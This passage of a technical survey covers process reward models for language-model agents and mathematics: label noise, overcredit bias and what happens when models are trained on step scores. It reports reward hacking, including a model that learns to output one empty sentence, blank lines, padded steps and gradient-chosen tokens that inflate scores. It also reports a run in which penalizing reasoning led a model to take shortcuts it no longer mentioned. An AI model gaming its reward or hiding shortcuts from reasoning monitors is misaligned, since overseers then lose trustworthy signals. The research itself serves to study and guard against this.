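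The last column reverses the ranking, though the differences are small and all three scorers did worse than a majority vote among the eight answers (66.2%). Choosing among answers tests only whether the final answer is right, so a scorer isn't penalized for missing a wrong step in a solution that still reaches the right answer. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, a scorer trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels found the error 3.8% of the time on average, compared with 38.2% for the scorer trained on human labels. Several published scorers also gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that their scores depended mostly on the answer.

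As a remedy, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only the samples where the continuations and the judge gave the same location for the error. About 40% remained, and training on them worked about as well as training on all the judge's labels. After this filtering, hard labels produced clearly better scorers than soft ones, probably because hard labels are closer to the yes-or-no judgments that ProcessBench tests.

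### How noisy the labels are

More recent work compares the labels themselves with human judgement. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) had seven models continue PRM800K solutions, eight times per step. The resulting hard labels matched the human ones for only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. A larger model did not necessarily produce better labels. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 65.5%.

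To correct false positives, they use a language model to check whether a later step in each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step in question. If so, the continuation no longer counts as a success for that step. In the mug example, an attempt in which the agent takes the cold mug out again would no longer count in favour of putting it in. This raised agreement with the human labels to at most 71.0%. The check can't fix false negatives, because a later failure doesn't show whether the earlier step was right. For those, the researchers train a scorer, replace any label that differs strongly from its prediction, and train again. ProcessBench F1 rose from 30.4 with the raw labels to 44.3 with the corrected ones and 57.4 after the repeated training.

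The direction of the errors depends on how capable the model is. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in ProcessBench and measured how often each model could solve each problem from the start. On problems a model rarely solved, its labels tended to place the first error too early, because the model failed even after correct steps. On problems a strong Qwen model usually solved, its labels tended to place the error too late, because the model could repair the first mistake and failed only after several. If agents behave the same way, labels will underrate good steps in early training rounds and overrate bad steps in later ones.

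To make labels from different models comparable, Ding and colleagues divide each step's success rate by the model's success rate on the whole problem and cap the result at 1. A step with a 30% success rate is labelled 0.75 if the model solves the problem 40% of the time, but 0.33 if it solves it 90% of the time. Failures by the weaker model count less against the step because that model often fails anyway.

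### Overcredit bias

A scorer trained on accurate labels can still tend to give wrong steps high scores. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) call this overcredit bias in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, and trace it partly to an imbalance in the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of complete solutions are. The second figure is much lower because a single wrong step makes the whole solution wrong. If each step had an independent 73.1% chance of being correct, only 15% of six-step solutions would be entirely correct.

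A scorer trained on such data starts with odds of 73.1 to 26.9, or about 2.7 to 1, that a step is correct. If a step has a feature that is twice as common in wrong steps as in right ones, the odds fall to 1.36 to 1. The step is still 58% likely to be right, so a scorer that fits the data perfectly will pass it. The scorer's probabilities are accurate for the mixture it was trained on, but too high for material with more mistakes, such as an agent's failed attempts.

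Agrawal and colleagues list how often five scorers recognize correct and wrong steps in mathematics. The last column is the plain average of the two rates.

| Scorer | Correct steps recognized | Wrong steps recognized | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 63.0% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 58.4% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 70.6% |
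| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 63.1% |

Qwen-PRM-7B, apparently the filtered scorer that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues released, passes 69% of wrong steps, while GenPRM-7B rejects nearly half of the correct ones. Since their averages are almost the same, the two seem to differ more in how readily they mark a step wrong than in how well they distinguish right steps from wrong ones. GPT-4o, a general model rather than a process reward model, is also lenient, so imbalanced step labels can't fully explain the leniency.

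To reduce false positives, Agrawal and colleagues train the scorer on pairs of steps, one correct and one wrong, that follow the same beginning, and reward it for scoring the correct one higher. PRM800K supplies about 26,000 such pairs. They bring the total to about 220,000 by treating a later step of the same solution as a wrong continuation at an earlier point. The false-positive rate on PRMBench, a test set of mathematical steps, fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, and choosing among finished answers became more accurate. Requiring a higher score to accept a step would also reduce false positives, but it would reject more correct steps and would not improve the choice among answers, because it leaves their ranking unchanged.

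The extra pairs would be harder to justify for agents, because an agent's steps can be out of the usual order and still be good. In a proof, writing down the root of an equation before the simplification that yields it is a mistake, but an agent can open the cabinet before heating the mug without doing anything wrong.

### A ceiling on best-of-N selection

The two kinds of error have different consequences when a scorer chooses among many samples. Suppose a share $p$ of the samples is right, and the scorer passes every right sample and a share $a$ of the wrong ones, where $a$ is the false-positive rate. It then picks at random among the samples it has passed. With enough samples, the chance that the chosen one is right approaches

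$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,a}.$$

More samples cannot raise accuracy above this ceiling, because wrong samples pass at the same rate in each new batch. With $p = 0.3$ and $a = 0.69$, the ceiling is $0.3/(0.3+0.483)$, or about 38%. Lowering $a$ to 0.47 raises the ceiling to about 48%. If the scorer makes no false positives but rejects some right samples, the ceiling is 100%, and the false negatives only increase the number of samples needed.

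That asymmetry holds only when one kind of error occurs alone. If the scorer also rejects a share $b$ of the right samples, the ceiling becomes

$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)\,a}.$$

With the rates in the table and $p = 0.3$, this gives 37% for Qwen-PRM-7B and 46% for GenPRM-7B. The stricter scorer does better even though it rejects nearly half of the correct samples.

These percentages are only illustrative, because the rates describe single steps and the formula describes whole answers. Suppose a scorer rejects an answer whenever any step fails, and its errors are independent. If each wrong step has a 69% chance of passing, an answer with three wrong steps passes about a third of the time ($0.69^3$). If the scorer recognizes 95% of correct steps, a right answer with eight steps passes only about two-thirds of the time. The formula fits better when an agent drafts several actions and a scorer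 picks one, as in Choudhury's experiments, because each sample is then a single step. Real scorers also give graded scores instead of a pass or fail, so picking the highest-scoring sample can do better than the ceiling if the top-scoring samples are mostly right, or worse if they are the ones the scorer overrates most.

### Reworded steps and broken logic

High false-positive rates show that scorers miss errors, but they don't show which changes to a solution affect its score. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues edited mathematical solutions and measured how the scores changed. Some edits rephrased, lengthened or shortened the reasoning but kept it intact, while others made it invalid by pairing the solution with a different question or inserting a false assumption. GPT-4o wrote the edits, and the researchers tested two 7-billion-parameter scorers, one from Skywork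 and one from Qwen.

Rewording should barely change a good scorer's scores, and in the vast majority of cases it changed them by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Broken logic gave mixed results. When the question no longer matched the solution, Skywork's scores typically fell by about 0.8, while Qwen's hardly changed. After a false assumption, Qwen's score often dropped by the full 1.0 but in many other cases did not change. Skywork's scores fell less overall.

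The contrast may arise partly because the scorers learned to predict different things. Skywork's scorer estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, which drops sharply if the solution is for another problem. Qwen's scorer was trained to find the first wrong step, and each line of a solution can follow from the one before even when the question has changed. A WebShop scorer with the same weakness would give high scores to a series of sensible clicks towards a lamp when the customer had asked for a chair.

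Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these models mainly detect fluent text, based partly on experiments in which they trained models against the scores. The edits alone support only the narrower conclusion that both scorers notice some broken logic, but of different kinds. A developer therefore can't infer from one successful test that a scorer will catch other errors.

### Scoring the steps of agents

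Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a step is a line of text and a reader can check it against the lines above. *AgentProcessBench*, the set of 1,000 labelled attempts described earlier, tests judgements of agents' steps. Fan and colleagues had five models attempt each of its 200 tasks. Two experts labelled every step independently, agreed on 89.1% of the steps and settled the rest by discussion. The experts could consult labels from three language models, so a second group relabelled 100 of the attempts without that help. Their labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps.

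Twenty language models then labelled the same attempts. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on, matched the experts on 81.6% of steps, not far below the second human group. The best open model reached 68.5%. A program that labelled every step as correct would score roughly 63%, judging from the published shares of correct steps, and eight of the eleven open models scored lower.

Finding the first mistake was harder. Gemini found it in 65.8% of attempts and the best open model in 52.0%. On the longest quarter of attempts, this accuracy fell by 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, and accuracy on individual steps fell by 4 to 13. A developer most needs to find the first mistake because later errors often follow from it.

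The two models that Fan and colleagues examined closely were biased towards labelling steps correct, as were most of the mathematical scorers, and the weaker model was more biased. Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and both models often marked them correct. Judges also missed small factual errors in long messages and failed to notice when agents repeated a failed action without changing anything. In other cases, they penalized correct steps for breaking rules that did not exist.

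Despite these errors, the labels carry some information. In one test on web-research tasks, a judge discarded attempts it predicted had failed, then used its step labels to choose among the rest. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode as the judge, the chosen attempt was right 64.2% of the time, compared with 56.6% when the judge used only its outcome prediction. These percentages are consistent with 53 tasks, so the gain would be four tasks with DeepSeek, compared with one with Gemini.

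Changing the scorer's training reward can counter leniency. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a scorer whose reward on failed attempts depends on its accuracy on correct steps multiplied by its accuracy on wrong steps. If an attempt has seven correct steps and three wrong ones, labelling all ten correct gives an overall accuracy of 70% but a product of 0. Labelling six of the correct steps and two of the wrong ones accurately gives a product of $6/7 \times 2/3 = 0.57$. Because the product stays at 0 until the scorer identifies a wrong step, 30% of the total reward depends on whether its verdict on the whole attempt is right.

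Another source of error is that judges usually see the whole attempt, as they did in *AgentProcessBench*, where the instructions only told them to avoid hindsight. He, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*. Their agents searched software projects for the files that needed changing, and a judge picked the step most to blame. Letting the judge also see what happened after each step moved its choice to a later step in 59 of 70 attempts and left it unchanged in 10. The average shift was more than half the length of the attempt. Two other judges showed the same tendency. The experiment shows that the verdict depends heavily on information the agent did not have. It doesn't show which verdict was right, because nobody knows which step was really to blame.

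Models also disagree with people more about steps than about results. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports lower agreement with human labels on process than on outcome in all three settings it compares, and attributes this to process judgments being more subjective.

### Why outcomes say less about an agent's steps

If step labels are expensive and subjective, a developer might want to train a judge on outcomes alone. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) have a model reason about an attempt, label each step and predict whether the attempt succeeded. The reward depends only on that prediction. This works very well in mathematics, where a 4-billion-parameter model's F1 on ProcessBench rose from 60.3 to 85.2. On *AgentProcessBench*, the same base model's accuracy at finding the first mistake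 rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. These metrics differ, but the researchers also compared gains in step accuracy with gains in outcome prediction, and found that improvement in predicting outcomes carried over to judging steps more strongly in mathematics than in agent tasks.

They explain the difference with a bound from information theory. Let $D$ be the outcome, $Y$ the true step labels, $Z$ the judge's written reasoning, $R$ what the judge knows before it starts reasoning, and $P_e$ how often it gets the outcome wrong. Then

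$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R).$$

The left side is the information that the reasoning contains about the steps. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is the initial uncertainty about the outcome, $H_b(P_e)$ is a penalty for wrong predictions, and $H(D \mid Y,R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the judge knew which steps were correct.

Suppose two outcomes are equally likely at first, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the trained judge predicts the wrong one 10% of the time, which subtracts 0.47 bits. In mathematics, the steps nearly determine the outcome, so the last term is close to 0 and the reasoning must contain at least about 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If 0.6 bits of uncertainty remain in an agent task after the steps are known, the right side is negative, so the bound doesn't require the reasoning to contain any information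 about the steps. The judge may still learn about them, but it can also predict the outcome well without doing so.

Fan, Cong and colleagues suggest that agents often fail because they omitted something, gathered too little evidence or explored without result. An agent can fail in any of these ways without taking a wrong step. Successful attempts can also include steps that don't help. In an example from *TrajEvolve* (2026), an ALFWorld agent had to put a clean knife on a side table. Replaying its successful attempt with individual steps removed showed that four actions, spent on two unrelated drawers, had contributed nothing.

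That test shows that the drawers were unnecessary, not that opening them was a mistake. *TrajEvolve* uses such labels to train a scorer for failed attempts, so the scorer could learn to penalize sensible searching.

### When records cannot show whether a step helped

More data won't help if the record omits something that affected both the agent's choice and the result. In the survey of credit assignment cited earlier, Zhang proves this with a single hidden bit. In an invented example of the proof, an online shop displays its checkout page in layout 1 half the time and in layout 0 otherwise. The agent sees the layout in a screenshot, but the layout isn't in the text log. The agent clicks "Confirm" in layout 1 and skips the button in layout 0, and every order succeeds.

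Here are two ways the shop might work. In shop A, the click is necessary for an order to succeed in layout 1 but makes no difference in layout 0. In shop B, the click makes no difference in layout 1 but cancels the order in layout 0.

| Layout | What the agent did | Reward | Reward for the other choice, shop A | Reward for the other choice, shop B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clicked | 1 | 0 | 1 |
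| 0 | Skipped | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In shop A, always clicking would succeed every time and always skipping the click would succeed half the time, so clicking raises the chance of success by 0.5 on average. In shop B, clicking lowers it by 0.5. The two shops produce identical text logs, in which half the attempts include the click and every attempt succeeds. A scorer trained only on these logs, however many there are, cannot determine whether the click helps or hurts. A language-model judge could guess using information about checkout pages, but that information would come from outside the logs.

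Hidden contents alone don't cause this problem. In the mug task, the agent can't see into closed drawers, so their contents can't influence which drawer it opens first. He et al. show that if the log contains everything the agent saw, only the random sampling of its words determines which action it takes in a given state. Comparing the outcomes of different actions is then as good as an experiment, provided the agent sometimes takes each one. The log no longer contains everything the agent saw if it omits a screenshot, or if software shortens the agent's history to save space.

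A developer who can restore the environment can also try both actions from the same state, hidden parts included. Zhang shows that this gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between them, as long as everything afterwards follows the same rules. In the shop, the developer would load each layout and try both clicking and skipping. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) makes a similar point about teams of agents that communicate only through recorded text. There the text is the whole state, as in mathematics, so a re-run is exact apart from sampling error, which isn't guaranteed when some of the state is hidden.

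Even where re-runs are valid, the effect of a single step is hard to measure. He et al. ran eight continuations from each of 190 points in 38 coding tasks and used 1,901 continuations in all, which took 12.7 hours. Only 5.3% of the estimated effects passed the usual test for significance, about what chance alone would produce, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The steps may still have had effects that the test couldn't detect. With eight continuations on each side of a step and a 50% chance of success, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of 25 percentage points, so most steps would need a very large effect to be detected.

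## What happens when agents are trained on step scores

When a scorer ranks a handful of drafted actions, an error matters only if the agent happens to draft an action that the scorer overrates. Training on the scores makes the agent more likely to produce overrated actions, which later updates then reinforce again.

### Why an overrated action gains probability

The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ weights each action by the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$. Agrawal and colleagues use it to explain why false positives are dangerous in training. For two actions $a$ and $b$ in the same state, it gives

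$$\frac{\pi^*(b \mid s)}{\pi^*(a \mid s)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,b)-r(s,a)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose the agent is at the microwave with the mug. The reference policy heats the mug 90% of the time and carries it cold to the cabinet 10% of the time. The true chance of success is 0.85 if the agent heats the mug and 0.35 if it carries the mug cold. The scorer correctly assigns 0.85 to heating the mug but assigns 0.95 to carrying it cold.

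| KL strength $\beta$ | Probability of the cold mug | Average score | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 11% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 23% | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 45% | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 0.02 | 94% | 0.94 | 0.38 |

As the penalty weakens, the agent gets worse even though the average score rises. If the scores had been accurate, training at $\beta = 0.1$ would have cut the probability of the cold mug to less than 0.1%.

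Only the difference between the scores matters, so underrating heating by 0.6 would do as much harm here as overrating the cold mug by 0.6. Agrawal and colleagues consider false positives worse, which makes more sense when the agent has many options. If the scorer underrates one of several good actions, the agent can still choose another. But a single bad action with a high enough score can draw probability away from all the good ones.

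### A rising score and a falling success rate

Choudhury observed this pattern in ALFWorld with a process reward model trained on 10,000 rollouts. The agent's success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, dropping from 82% to 70%, while the reward model's score on validation data kept rising. The agents described earlier, which Liu, Guo and colleagues trained with GRPO on a predicted outcome, went through the same rise and fall.

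Choudhury gives two possible causes of the decline. The agent may have moved too far from the behaviour that the scorer learned from, or the scorer may have had too few rollouts to learn from. Choudhury sets out to test the second explanation by comparing 10,000 rollouts with 70,000, but shows the diverging curves only for 10,000, so the paper doesn't establish that more rollouts would have prevented the decline.

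Choudhury also looked for a warning sign that doesn't require measuring success. Several process reward models, each trained on a different part of the data, scored the same agent. If the models had made different mistakes, an agent that exploited one model would have scored badly with the others, but all the scores kept rising. The models had all learned from rollouts of the same kind of agent, so they probably lacked examples of the same situations.

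The remaining option is to measure the success rate itself. A developer who does this regularly can keep the version from step 400 and lose only the compute used afterwards. This is easy in a household simulator but harder on a live website or with real customers, because each measurement takes many complete attempts.

### Turn rewards that made a customer-service agent worse

Hand-written scoring rules can mislead an agent, just as a trained scoring model can. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues trained agents to handle airline bookings for simulated customers. A program compared each tool call with a list of correct calls. An exact match scored 1 point and a partial match scored 0.5 to 0.99. A call that only looked something up scored 0.3, and any other change to a booking scored 0.1. Errors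 scored -0.1 and repeated calls scored -0.2.

The researchers tested each agent four times on 50 new tasks. The table gives the share of attempts that left the booking database in the right state.

| Training | 4-billion-parameter agent | 30-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| Outcome reward only | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| Original turn rewards | 57.3% | 54.0% |
| Recalibrated turn rewards | 66.7% | 69.5% |

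With the original turn rewards, both agents ended up worse than before training. Modecrua and colleagues attribute this partly to lookups, which were equally common in successful and failed attempts. Their training method normalizes the turn rewards and then adds the outcome advantage, so a lookup in a failed attempt might gain 0.05 from its turn reward and lose 0.87 because of the outcome. Training therefore discouraged the lookups that the 0.3-point reward was meant to encourage. The recalibrated version bases rewards on how strongly each type of call correlates with success, which reduced the reward for lookups to 0 and turned the 0.1-point reward for unmatched changes into a penalty.

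The 14-point gap for the larger agent is not a clean measure of the damage, though. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of it to a lower learning rate and 5% to advantages that pointed the wrong way. The run with turn rewards also lasted 187 steps, compared with 60 for the outcome-only run in the table. Another outcome-only run, which used standard GRPO for 480 steps, also ended at 54.0%.

The smaller agent's two runs had more similar learning rates, so its 7.3-point gap is better evidence against the original rewards. But that run was also longer, and the outcome-only agent declined after step 70. The recalibrated rewards' lead of about 2 points over outcome rewards is within the noise for 200 attempts. The smaller agent's 66.7% is the top of a reported range that starts at 59.1%.

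### What a model learns from scores alone

In mathematics, researchers can train a model without an outcome reward to see what behavior the scorer itself reinforces. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult high-school competition, with a process reward model's scores as the only reward.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork scorer, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With Qwen's 7-billion-parameter scorer, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The model had learned to answer every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which scored well because Qwen's scorer is designed to detect wrong steps and this sentence doesn't contain one.

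To find out what the Skywork scorer had rewarded, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. By this measure, 43% of the gain came from style ($0.169/0.395$). The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but little of it can have come from better mathematics, because accuracy on the training problems hardly changed.

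These problems were far too hard for such a small model, so it produced almost no correct solutions for training to reinforce. Training on final answers might have failed too. The experiment shows that scores can rise to near the maximum without accuracy improving, but it is weaker evidence of how much accuracy a capable model would lose.

Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for text that inflates the scores. They took eight flawed solutions and used the scorer's gradients to choose 100 tokens to append to each one. With the small Skywork scorer, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same tokens raised the score of eight flawed solutions to other problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The method was much less effective on the larger Skywork model, where scores reached only about 0.35.

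The token attack's search failed on Qwen's scorer, ending with lower scores than it started with. Ordinary training found a high-scoring answer within 100 steps, so a developer who had relied on the attack to test this scorer would have wrongly concluded that it was safe to train on.

### Valuing a solution by its worst step

If training adds up step scores, a model can raise its total by writing more steps. PURE, a method from the 2025 paper *Stop Summation*, instead values a solution by its lowest-scoring step. Suppose the four steps of a solution score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, for a sum of 2.8 and a minimum of 0.2. Adding three empty remarks that score 0.9 each would raise the sum to 5.5 but leave the minimum at 0.2. The model can raise the minimum only by fixing the bad step or leaving it out.

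According to Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, PURE uses an approximate minimum and passes the result back to individual tokens as advantages. A standard smooth approximation is a weighted average in which low scores get far more weight:

$$\frac{\sum_t r_t\,e^{-r_t/T}}{\sum_t e^{-r_t/T}}.$$

With a temperature $T$ of 0.1, the four scores above give 0.203, almost exactly the minimum.

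Taking the minimum step score favors short solutions, because fewer steps mean fewer chances of a bad one. Tiwari and colleagues' Qwen experiment also used the minimum, and the model's best response was a single harmless sentence. PURE removes the incentive to pad a solution but can create an incentive to write almost nothing, similar to the inaction trap that Li and Shi found with penalties. *Stop Summation* concluded that models would inevitably exploit a process reward model if its scores were the only reward, and recommended checking the final answer on some problems.

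For agents, the minimum also treats every mistake as final. An agent that puts the cold mug in the cabinet, notices, and goes back to heat it would get the same value as one that never noticed, because that one mistake sets the value. This suits proofs, which one false line can ruin, and actions that can't be undone, such as buying the wrong product. It works much less well for tasks where good agents explore and recover.

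### Two scorers that failed differently

Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE to compare two scorers built on the same 14-billion-parameter language model and trained on the same solutions from PRM800K. The first learned from the human labels, while the second used none. The second scorer predicted and marked where each solution in a batch first went wrong. Its reward increased with the probability that the original language model assigned to these marks when given the whole batch.

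The two scorers were equally good at choosing among eight finished answers, with average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1%, but training on their scores produced very different results. The table gives average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks for three models, each trained with three random seeds. An asterisk means that at least one run collapsed and the figure uses the last version saved before the collapse.

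| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 47.7% | 43.2% | 52.6% |
| Scorer with human labels | Collapsed too early to test | 45.8%* | Collapsed too early to test |
| Scorer without labels | 48.6%* | 47.3% | 54.3% |

With the human-labelled scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed before iteration 50 of 532. Adding a reward for correct final answers on 10% of the problems, as PURE recommends, didn't prevent this. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed after about 30 iterations and began to submit blank lines, which the scorer rated highly. With the unlabelled scorer, Qwen2.5-7B lasted about 100 iterations, then began to stop after one sensible first step. Blank lines and one-step answers both avoid a low minimum step score. The two mathematics models finished training on the unlabelled scores without collapsing.

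This scorer is worse at locating errors than the best supervised ones, but it was safer to train on. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy doesn't fully predict its usefulness, though they haven't fully explained why the unlabelled scorer is more robust. The results also suggest that training without an outcome reward doesn't always lead to collapse, at least over a few hundred iterations. For the smallest model, training on the unlabelled scores gave clearly better results than training on final-answer checks.

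The collapses were easy to see because response length dropped sharply and the model moved abruptly away from the reference policy. A developer can track both measures with almost no overhead, but these measures wouldn't reveal a gradual decline or a model that learns to write long, impressive-looking but wrong solutions, as Tiwari and colleagues' model did with the Skywork scorer.

### When a penalty reaches the written reasoning

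An agent's turn includes its written reasoning, so a step score can change what the agent writes about its actions as well as the actions themselves. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the training run as small and not part of any production model.

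During training, the model's reasoning contained terms related to shortcuts 61% less often, but features of its solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46.

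In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Penalizing the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, although one small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

The same could happen with a language-model judge that reads an agent's reasoning along with its action. If the judge marks down a turn in which the agent admits it is guessing, the agent can raise its score by guessing less or by not admitting it. Showing the judge only the action and the environment's response removes the direct reward for better-sounding reasoning. It also makes some turns harder to judge, because the reasoning may be the only sign of why the agent opened a particular drawer.

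### What retraining, KL limits and more labels achieve

Retraining the scorer has the best support in agent experiments. In each of Choudhury's three rounds, the success rate rose and then levelled off, which Choudhury attributes to the agent exploiting the scorer in situations it hadn't been trained on. Training a new scorer on the latest agent's rollouts allowed further progress, and success rose from 73.9% after the first round to 85.8% after the second. The second round's gains also came sooner, within 150 training steps, probably because the new scorer had been trained on more successful attempts. The third round added only 2.3 points, and Choudhury suspects that the 3-billion-parameter model had reached its limit. Each retraining requires new rollouts with known outcomes, so it doesn't help where success is hard to check.

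A KL penalty slows the damage, but training still pushes the agent in the same direction. In the microwave example, the cold mug gains probability at every value of $\beta$. Choudhury trained an agent with a KL penalty, and its success rate still fell. The runs that collapsed in Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments also had a KL penalty, though a weak one. These results show that a KL penalty can be too weak to prevent exploitation, but not how strong it would need to be.

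A strong limit on how far training can move an agent from its base model may also suppress useful signals. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer by clicking on the screen or calling software tools. The agent earned a bonus for each successful tool call that changed something and that it hadn't already made in the same attempt. When a KL penalty kept the agent close to the base model, the penalty outweighed the bonus at each step and cancelled its effect. Developers therefore have to choose a limit that permits good changes and prevents bad ones, even though the size of a change doesn't show whether it is good.

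Evidence is mixed on whether adding labels makes a scorer harder to exploit. Agrawal and colleagues trained a scorer on pairs of right and wrong steps to reduce false positives, and they report that training models on its scores also gave better results. But Gadetsky and colleagues' human-labelled scorer failed sooner than the one without labels. Tiwari and colleagues cite a 2023 study of reward models for whole responses, in which larger models delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Labels from an agent's early rollouts can't cover situations the agent reaches only after more training, so labelling new rollouts may help more than labelling additional old ones.

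Learned step rewards have nevertheless improved agents in several of the experiments described earlier, including Choudhury's three rounds in ALFWorld and the iStar runs in WebShop and VisualSokoban. iStar also rewards the outcome, so a high step score is never the agent's only way to earn reward. The agents in *SPA-RL* improved with a fixed scorer, but they trained for only one pass over the data. The decline in Choudhury's experiment began after 400 steps of apparent success, so such a short run can't show whether a fixed scorer would remain safe in longer training.

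## Combining step signals with the outcome reward

An unreliable step score does less harm if the outcome reward limits its influence. The loosest limit is to add the two rewards, and the tightest is to use step scores only to choose which attempts the agent learns from. However, a tight limit can also discard correct scores when the agent most needs them, such as when every attempt fails.

### Adding the two rewards

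Suppose a scorer rates every turn from 0 to 1, and the developer adds a tenth of each rating to the outcome reward. In the mug task, rollout A succeeds in eight turns with an average rating of 0.7, for a total of 1.56. Rollout B heats the mug, leaves it on the countertop and fills the rest of its 30 turns with sensible-looking actions. Its average rating is 0.6, for a total of 1.80. If rollouts C and D fail after 30 turns with average ratings of 0.2, they receive 0.60 each. GRPO's advantages are then 0.67 for A, 1.05 for B and −0.86 for C and D, so training reinforces the failed rollout B more than the successful rollout A.

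Averaging the step scores instead of summing them can keep wrong solutions from outranking correct ones, but the model can still raise its score by adding unnecessary steps. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested this in mathematics, multiplying the average step score by 0.8 and adding it to the outcome reward. With scores between 0 and 1, no wrong solution can outrank a correct one. The model still learned to exploit the scorer by writing ever longer solutions full of repetitive steps. For example, if a solution has two steps that score 0.9 and 0.2, its average is 0.55, and adding four restatements that score 0.9 each raises the average to 0.78. The outcome reward can't prevent this when the solutions in a group are all correct or all wrong, because only the step scores then determine the ranking. GRPO's normalization also scales up the differences between those scores, so they affect training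 as much as differences in outcome would.

Scorers also tend to overrate wrong solutions that read fluently. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore subtracts the average score of solutions with the same outcome from each score before adding it to the outcome reward. If three wrong solutions score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, subtracting their average of 0.8 leaves 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The scores still rank the wrong solutions, but they no longer raise the average reward for those solutions.

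Developers also have to choose whether to normalize before or after adding. If they add the raw rewards, the balance between the two depends on how much each happens to vary within a group, so it changes from task to task. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) instead computes one advantage from task success and another from the validity of the agent's tool calls, and gives every token

$$\hat A = (1-\lambda)\,A^{\text{success}} + \lambda\,A^{\text{tool}}.$$

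The weight $\lambda$ now means the same thing in every group, but small differences count as much as large ones. Suppose only the first of four rollouts succeeds, and its tool calls score 0.9 for validity while those of the other three score 1.0. The success advantages are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the validity advantages are −1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. At $\lambda = 0.5$ they cancel, and at any higher value the failed rollouts get a higher combined advantage than the successful one because of a 0.1 difference in validity. Adding the raw rewards would have given the successful rollout 1.9 and the others 1 each.

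*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts penalties for errors from the outcome reward, keeping the total penalty for an attempt below the gap between success and failure. If success earns 1, failure earns 0 and the total penalty is at most 0.4, every turn of a successful attempt scores at least 0.6 and every turn of a failed one at most 0. After each attempt, the agent's own model lists its errors, giving the type, the turn and an exact quotation for each, and a program discards any error whose quotation doesn't appear in that turn. A regression on attempts at the same task estimates how strongly each type of error is associated with failure, which sets the relative sizes of the penalties.

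In 59% to 64% of Zhu and colleagues' ALFWorld training groups, every attempt had the same outcome, so GRPO could learn nothing from them. With the penalties, 95% of all groups provided a usable signal. A 4-billion-parameter agent trained with the penalties solved 91.0% of the unseen tasks, compared with 71.6% for GRPO from the same starting checkpoint. A variant without the cap, which also kept the penalty sizes fixed during training, solved 89.6%, two fewer of the 134 tasks, so there is little evidence that the cap itself improved results. The penalties were often misplaced. In 82 of 300 failed attempts, the largest penalty fell on the exact turn that an independent language-model judge considered decisive.

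### Counting step rewards only after a success

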